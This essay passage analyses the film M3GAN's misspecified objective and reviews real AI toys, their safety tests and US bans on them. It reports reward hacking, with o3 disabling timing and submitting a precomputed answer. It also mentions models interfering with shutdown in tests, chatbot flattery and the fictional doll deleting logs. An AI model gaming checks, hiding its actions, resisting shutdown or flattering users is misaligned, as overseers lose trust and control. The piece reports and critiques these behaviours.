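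Mowshowitz tried to defend the scene in two ways. He first suggested that the doll's goal drifts. It needs to survive to protect Cady, and after repeated attacks it comes to value survival for its own sake. He also suggested, in what he called a "galaxy brain take", that the doll is lying. It knows it has lost and insults Cady so that she will stop loving it and turn to Gemma. He conceded that the film-makers probably didn't intend this, and Aaronson objected that with enough ingenuity one could explain away anything in the film. The objection is fair, but it applies much less to the first suggestion, which fits how the doll's behaviour changes over the film.

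But if the goal drifted, Johnstone's defence fails at the moment that matters most, because a doll that has made itself its own primary user isn't doing what Gemma told it to do. Eden (2024), in *A Sentimental Android?*, reads the line as the point where the doll frees itself from serving others, and argues that the film is mainly about what society expects of women and least about technology. Johnstone may have had the attack on Cady in mind when he mentioned "one thing wrong" in 2025, though he didn't say so. If he did mean the attack, he was counting the four deaths as part of what the doll was told to do.

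### Damage, deleted logs and self-awareness

A plainer explanation is that the doll is broken, but this could explain only part of its behavior. It begins to act more independently and to kill only after the dog mauls it and bites Cady, so the damage may have weakened some restraint. A hardware fault would mean that neither the instruction nor the upbringing was to blame. However, the doll had ignored an order to turn off before the dog touched it, in the same scene in which it looked up how Cady's parents died. The damage also doesn't explain why the doll's first victim was the dog that had bitten Cady.

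The deleted logs count more heavily against Johnstone. The doll buries the dog, and when Gemma looks through its video files she finds a glimpse of Brandon and then corrupted data. Hiding what it did is compatible with the doll's objective, since Gemma would shut it down if she knew, but it also means the doll knows she would disapprove. Creative Screenwriting summarises Johnstone as saying that the doll can't understand why Gemma wants to kill it, because it believes it is doing the right thing. But destroying the evidence shows that the doll understands her reasons fairly well, whatever it believes about right and wrong.

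The doll's apparent self-awareness is harder to judge. When Gemma says that everything dies, the doll asks, "Will I die?" It could be starting to fear death, or it could be asking because it must stay intact to do its job. West describes the doll as growing more self-aware with each of Gemma's updates. Johnstone said in 2025 that he didn't want it to be fully self-aware even in the sequel, where its programming still drives it. The first film allows both views, though the doll's "me" in the last scene is hard to explain as programming alone.

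### Objectives in real AI systems

A misspecified objective is a goal that leaves out something its author wanted, so that achieving it as stated does harm. Gemma's instruction to protect Cady would be misspecified even if M3GAN killed no one, because Gemma also wants Cady to grieve, make friends and put up with being told no.

Real examples are less violent. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, describes several. On one set of AI research tasks, OpenAI's model o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%). In one task, it was supposed to make a piece of code run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, submitted that, and disabled the timing. On a larger set of tasks it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts, probably in part because it couldn't see how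 METR scored them. Like the doll with its deleted logs, o3 could identify what people wanted but did something else. When METR asked it ten times whether its trick with the code was what the user had wanted, it answered no every time.

Current language models get their aims, so far as they have any, from training, rather than from one ruling command like the doll's. Developers first train them to predict text, then reward the answers and actions that people or automated checks rate highly. Users add their own instructions afterward. Yair Halberstadt, commenting under Aaronson's review, illustrated how this training can go wrong. Suppose developers reward a program for bringing a figure close to a target, but in training the target is always on the right. The program may learn to move the figure to the right, and keep doing so when someone moves the target to the left, even though the developers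 stated the goal correctly.

Johnstone's second explanation, that Gemma didn't train the doll properly, is therefore closer to how current models go wrong than the explanation that a single sentence was badly worded. The comparison with raising a child is limited, though, because the program in Halberstadt's example would not benefit from affection and needs more varied training.

His worry about the off switch has a real counterpart. In laboratory tests, some language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down so that they could finish a task. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models, which ranks human control above finishing a task, THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A doll that followed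 such a code would have turned off when Gemma told it to, even if it believed Cady was in danger. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. Until training makes a model obey it, a shutdown rule has the same weakness as Gemma's spoken command, because it works only if the software complies.

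## From the film to real AI toys and chatbots

When Collider asked Johnstone about working with an animatronic doll, he said that the technology for a real one did not quite exist yet but would "maybe, in five or 10 years' time". This aside in an answer about puppetry was the closest he came to a forecast. Counted from January 2023, his estimate would put a working doll between 2028 and 2033.

Later that month, Johnstone told /Film that the doll's ability to converse, at least, was already becoming real. He said that one of the film's consultants, "Peter Abell", had been involved in ChatGPT and had told him about programs that could hold a conversation, as the doll was meant to. The name may be a mishearing of Pieter Abbeel, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, who worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. If so, Johnstone overstated the link, because Abbeel left about five years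 before ChatGPT came out. It is still plausible that the consultant told him about such programs, since OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020, a year before filming.

Johnstone had tried ChatGPT as a writer and thought it could turn a heap of ideas into a half-decent first draft. When he asked it for a film plot, it wrote that the mystery deepened. He asked how, and it more or less repeated itself. While he sat thinking, he said, it "kept trying to please me". ChatGPT wrote only in reply to messages at the time, so he was probably watching one long answer appear. But the eagerness to please that he noticed is real, because training on people's ratings favours agreeable answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much. Johnstone found the exchange so strange that his film sometimes seemed no more absurd than real life.

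Johnstone's real-world examples in these interviews were phones, tablets and ChatGPT. He does not seem to have named any smart toy then on sale, although the American company Embodied had been selling Moxie, a companion robot for children, since 2020.

### What robot experts expected

Kate Darling, who studies the ethics of robots at the MIT Media Lab, was more sceptical than Johnstone. In Demopoulos's *How soon will M3gan become reality?* (2023), she said the world was far from a real-life version of the doll. BBC Science Focus said such a toy probably wouldn't be possible "at any point soon". An AI expert who reviewed the film for VICE thought the capabilities might come in two or three years but take much longer to reach the shops. The expert pointed out that video phones existed in the 1970s but caught on only with the iPhone.

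Toys that can hold a conversation went on sale sooner than that. In December 2023, eleven months after *M3GAN* opened, the Californian start-up Curio began taking orders for plush toys that use a language model to talk.

Darling also warned that a company could hold a child's relationship with a doll "hostage", even if the doll couldn't walk, for example by charging $10,000 for a software upgrade (quoted in The Mary Sue, 2023). Moxie's owners faced a related problem in December 2024, when Embodied ran out of money and announced that it would shut down the servers the robot depended on. Parents who had paid about $800 had to explain to their children that their robot friend was going away. Embodied later released software that let owners keep their robots running, but the episode resembled Cady's loss of the doll more than anything Johnstone mentioned.

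### The toys on sale

In 2015, privacy and children's groups campaigned against Mattel's Hello Barbie, a doll that sent recordings of children to a server so that software could choose a scripted reply. In 2017, Germany's telecoms regulator banned another talking doll, My Friend Cayla, as a concealed listening device and told parents to destroy it.

Those dolls picked from lines that people had written. A current AI toy is usually a plush animal or small robot with a microphone, a speaker and an internet connection. Software turns the child's speech into text and sends it to a language model on a server, along with hidden instructions to behave as, say, a friendly bear. The model writes a reply and the toy speaks it.

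Toy companies often have no language model of their own. According to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, found in March 2026 that more than 20 toys ran on OpenAI's models. The group's researchers built their own teddy-bear chatbots in 15 minutes and found that the major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. Yet OpenAI's terms bar children under 13 from using ChatGPT themselves.

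NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season* reported that AI toys were sold mostly online in late 2025 and were more popular in Asia than elsewhere. A year later, child-safety campaigners counted more than 50 on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reported on a letter to Amazon and eBay in which they pointed to listings for toys that could supposedly copy a relative's voice or track a child's emotional growth. They also found that many listings promoted toys for three-year-olds but gave an age setting of 16 to 18.

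### What the tests found

PIRG has published an annual report on dangerous toys for four decades, and in 2025 it added chatbots to the usual hazards, such as magnets and button batteries. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) talked to four toys to see how they would respond. Data Privacy and Security Insider lists the four as Curio's stuffed rocket Grok, FoloToy's teddy bear Kumma, and two robots, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Their makers aimed them at children between three and twelve.

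Kumma did worst. It discussed sex at length, bringing up ideas the testers had not mentioned, and told them where to find knives and matches. Two toys sometimes discouraged the testers from leaving, according to the passage that FlowingData (2025) reproduced. NPR's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) reported that FoloToy suspended sales after the report and that OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models.

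In 2026 PIRG tested seven toys, and Daily Voice describes very mixed results:

- Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations, even in long chats.
- The GoLabs AI Panda, which costs $120, listed ten places in a house to look for knives and explained how to light a match, with advice on avoiding burns.
- Alilo's plastic bunny, for children from three up, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running. After the first tests, the company had promised a "rigorous and detailed review".
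- Curio's Grok and a robotic pet called Ropet Kamomo listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. The Ropet also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in a mode that its maker says prevents new photographs.

The safety filters on the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on. One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, and the instruction to act like a child's toy becomes a smaller part of it as the conversation grows.

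These tests show what a toy can say, but not how often a child will hear it, a point GeekRadar's *New York’s chatbot toy ban starts in February* (2026) makes about PIRG's seven products. *Child advocacy groups urge major retailers to stop AI toy sales* (Carley, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Common Sense Media, a group that rates media for families, judged more than a quarter of AI toy responses unsuitable for children. That figure still depends on what the testers asked. Few three-year-olds will ask a toy rabbit about bondage, but many might ask where the matches are, so the answers about household dangers are probably more worrying.

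Kumma's improvement suggests that a company can fix much of the bad content if it tries. Stopping a toy from seeming sad when a child leaves is a different kind of fix, because the toy is meant to be a companion. R.J. Cross, who leads PIRG's research, warned that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first children raised with AI companions grow up. Johnstone made the same complaint about phones and tablets, but Cross has a better case because researchers have studied screens for decades and AI toys only briefly.

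### Which of the doll's abilities exist

| Ability of the doll | In toys on sale | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Open conversation | Yes | Yes, in chatbots |
| Remembering earlier talks | Yes, in some | Yes, in chatbots |
| Reading emotions from a face | Not shown to work reliably | Software can label expressions, but often misjudges feelings |
| A child-sized body that walks and dances | No | Yes, in some humanoid robots |
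| Looking after a child alone | No | No |

M3GAN's body is less far-fetched than it was in 2023. In 2024, the Chinese company Unitree launched the G1, a humanoid robot roughly as tall as an eight-year-old, at about $16,000. The G1 is not a toy, and although it can dance and kick, that doesn't mean it could get a struggling child into a coat.

Johnstone's forecast therefore looks too cautious about the doll's conversation. His forecast for the whole doll could still prove right, since the earliest date he gave is more than a year away. The toys already have the abilities that his parenting allegory depends on, because Cady grows attached to the doll through talk and attention, and probably would have done so even if it couldn't walk.

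### Evidence of benefit

There appears to be no published trial showing that current AI toys benefit children. The best evidence comes from a simpler machine. In a 2022 study in *Child Development*, Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from a person or a conversational program, with or without questions along the way. The questions helped children understand the story, and the program achieved about the same benefit as a human reader.

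That supports a toy that asks good questions about a book for 15 minutes, but we can infer little from it about a toy that offers friendship all day. The program also followed a script, which kept it off dangerous topics such as knives. Brookings' *Why AI toys shouldn't make the list this holiday season* (2026) uses a different standard, that a good toy is 90% child and 10% toy. A bear that supplies half the conversation fails that standard, but so does an adult reading aloud, so the rule works better for free play than for learning.

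### The bans in California and New York

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's moratorium on AI toys into law on 10 September 2026. From January 2027 until January 2031, nobody in the state may make or sell a toy for children under 16 that has a companion chatbot. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over time. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. Padilla, the bill's author, wants to use the time to write safety standards. An analysis by the California Legislature lists the state's retailers' association among the bill's opponents.

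King (2026) reports in *New York bans AI chatbot toys* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the five-year ban at a Harlem toy shop on 24 November. The ban starts on 22 February 2027, after the Christmas shopping season, and covers toys for children aged 12 or under. Sellers who break it risk penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation. According to GeekRadar, New York's definition requires an AI companion to remember the user, ask about feelings without a prompt, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

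The doll does all three and would be illegal in both states, though Gemma's employer could still make it in Seattle. New York's ban doesn't cover a toy bear that keeps no memory of the child, even if it tells the child where to find knives. California's wording may allow such a bear too. The bans address attachment, which researchers have barely studied, better than they address the dangerous answers that testers recorded.

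The Toy Association, which represents American manufacturers, opposes moratoriums and prefers to study the products. It has a point, since a four-year ban alone would not show how using AI toys for that long affects children. But Alilo had a year to fix its rabbit and failed. A pause would also give regulators time to set content tests, which don't depend on long-term studies of children.

The law is weaker elsewhere. Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* reported that by June 2026, members of Congress had introduced a federal bill and a Maryland bill had failed. In their November letter, the campaigners, more than 155 groups and experts, asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales until independent tests show that the toys are safe. Both companies answered with general statements about safety and the law, and neither announced a suspension.

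California also limited how long minors may talk to ordinary chatbots. Newsom signed that law on the same day as the toy ban. In *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, Lecher (2026) quotes him saying that parents can't compete with the engineering and end up feeling like "a lousy parent". Johnstone had been saying much the same to film websites since 2022.

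### Johnstone's view in 2025

By the time of the sequel, Johnstone thought real life had caught up with his film. He told Gray that people were having "weird, uncanny conversations" with ChatGPT, the way Cady talked to the doll. He still worried about children and devices, but he also thought the fear of AI had become something like a "Satanic Panic", the wave of false accusations in 1980s America that devil-worshippers were abusing children. He said AI was here to stay and the sequel needed to deal with that.

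The comparison is poor because the cults in the Satanic Panic did not exist, whereas the chatbots do, and some of the harm is real. Lecher reports that California's chatbot law is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips. Johnstone was speaking before that case became public. The film scholar Adam Daniel gives a milder account in *From HAL 9000 to M3GAN* (2025), in which people often feel anxiety and fear before they learn to manage a new technology. That describes Johnstone's own path fairly well, though people can also get used to things that are bad for them.

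Johnstone remained interested in regulation. In January 2023 he said that everyone was struggling to regulate the technology, and in Gingold's *Gerard Johnstone on exploring AI, keeping things practical and more* (2025) he called regulation "something I'm really interested in". He told Hot Press that AI was like a new nuclear arms race, with countries scrambling to be first. Ideally, regulation and understanding would come before release, he said, but "that's not the world we live in". The comparison makes regulation seem urgent but nearly hopeless, since a country that slows down alone may lose. That argument is much weaker for toys, because no state gives up a military advantage by keeping chatbots out of them. Two American states have now put regulation ahead of release, which he thought the world would not do.

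*M3GAN 2.0* portrays campaigners for AI regulation harshly. Gemma now campaigns for government oversight of AI, and Johnstone told Gingold that this work leads her to neglect her duties as a parent again. Her boyfriend Christian, a fellow campaigner, turns out to be using the military robot to frighten the world into banning AI. A viewer could reasonably come away more suspicious of AI's critics than of its makers. Williams and colleagues, however, think such films can help win public support for regulation.

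Johnstone was just as divided about the industry. After the first film, people in the technology industry welcomed him, and his tour of Silicon Valley helped persuade him that the doll was neither good nor bad. Yet he told the Motion Picture Association that the arrogance of technology leaders bothered him, and that they could run towards the future because they had already bought their bunkers. His gentler view of AI therefore came partly from an industry that stood to benefit from it and whose leaders he distrusted.

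Johnstone's hopes for AI are also in tension with his fears about work. He hoped that AI would free some of his working hours for his sons. In Gray's *Director Gerard Johnstone on embracing a more ambitious tone for M3GAN 2.0* (2025), he asked how to avoid creating a "useless class" if AI can do everything. The phrase is best known from the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses it for people whose labour nobody needs. A director would benefit from five free hours a week if he kept his job, but if AI freed forty, he might no longer have one. Whether AI gives parents time or takes away their living depends largely on who benefits from the saved work. Johnstone did not address that question, and he told Gray that he didn't know the answers.

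Johnstone told Hot Press that *M3GAN 2.0* had a strict no-AI policy, and he gave Universal credit for it. He admitted that he understood the temptation to use AI when a production needs something fast. Two years earlier he had cheerfully described how ChatGPT could draft a film treatment, but Hollywood's writers and actors had since gone on strike, partly over AI.
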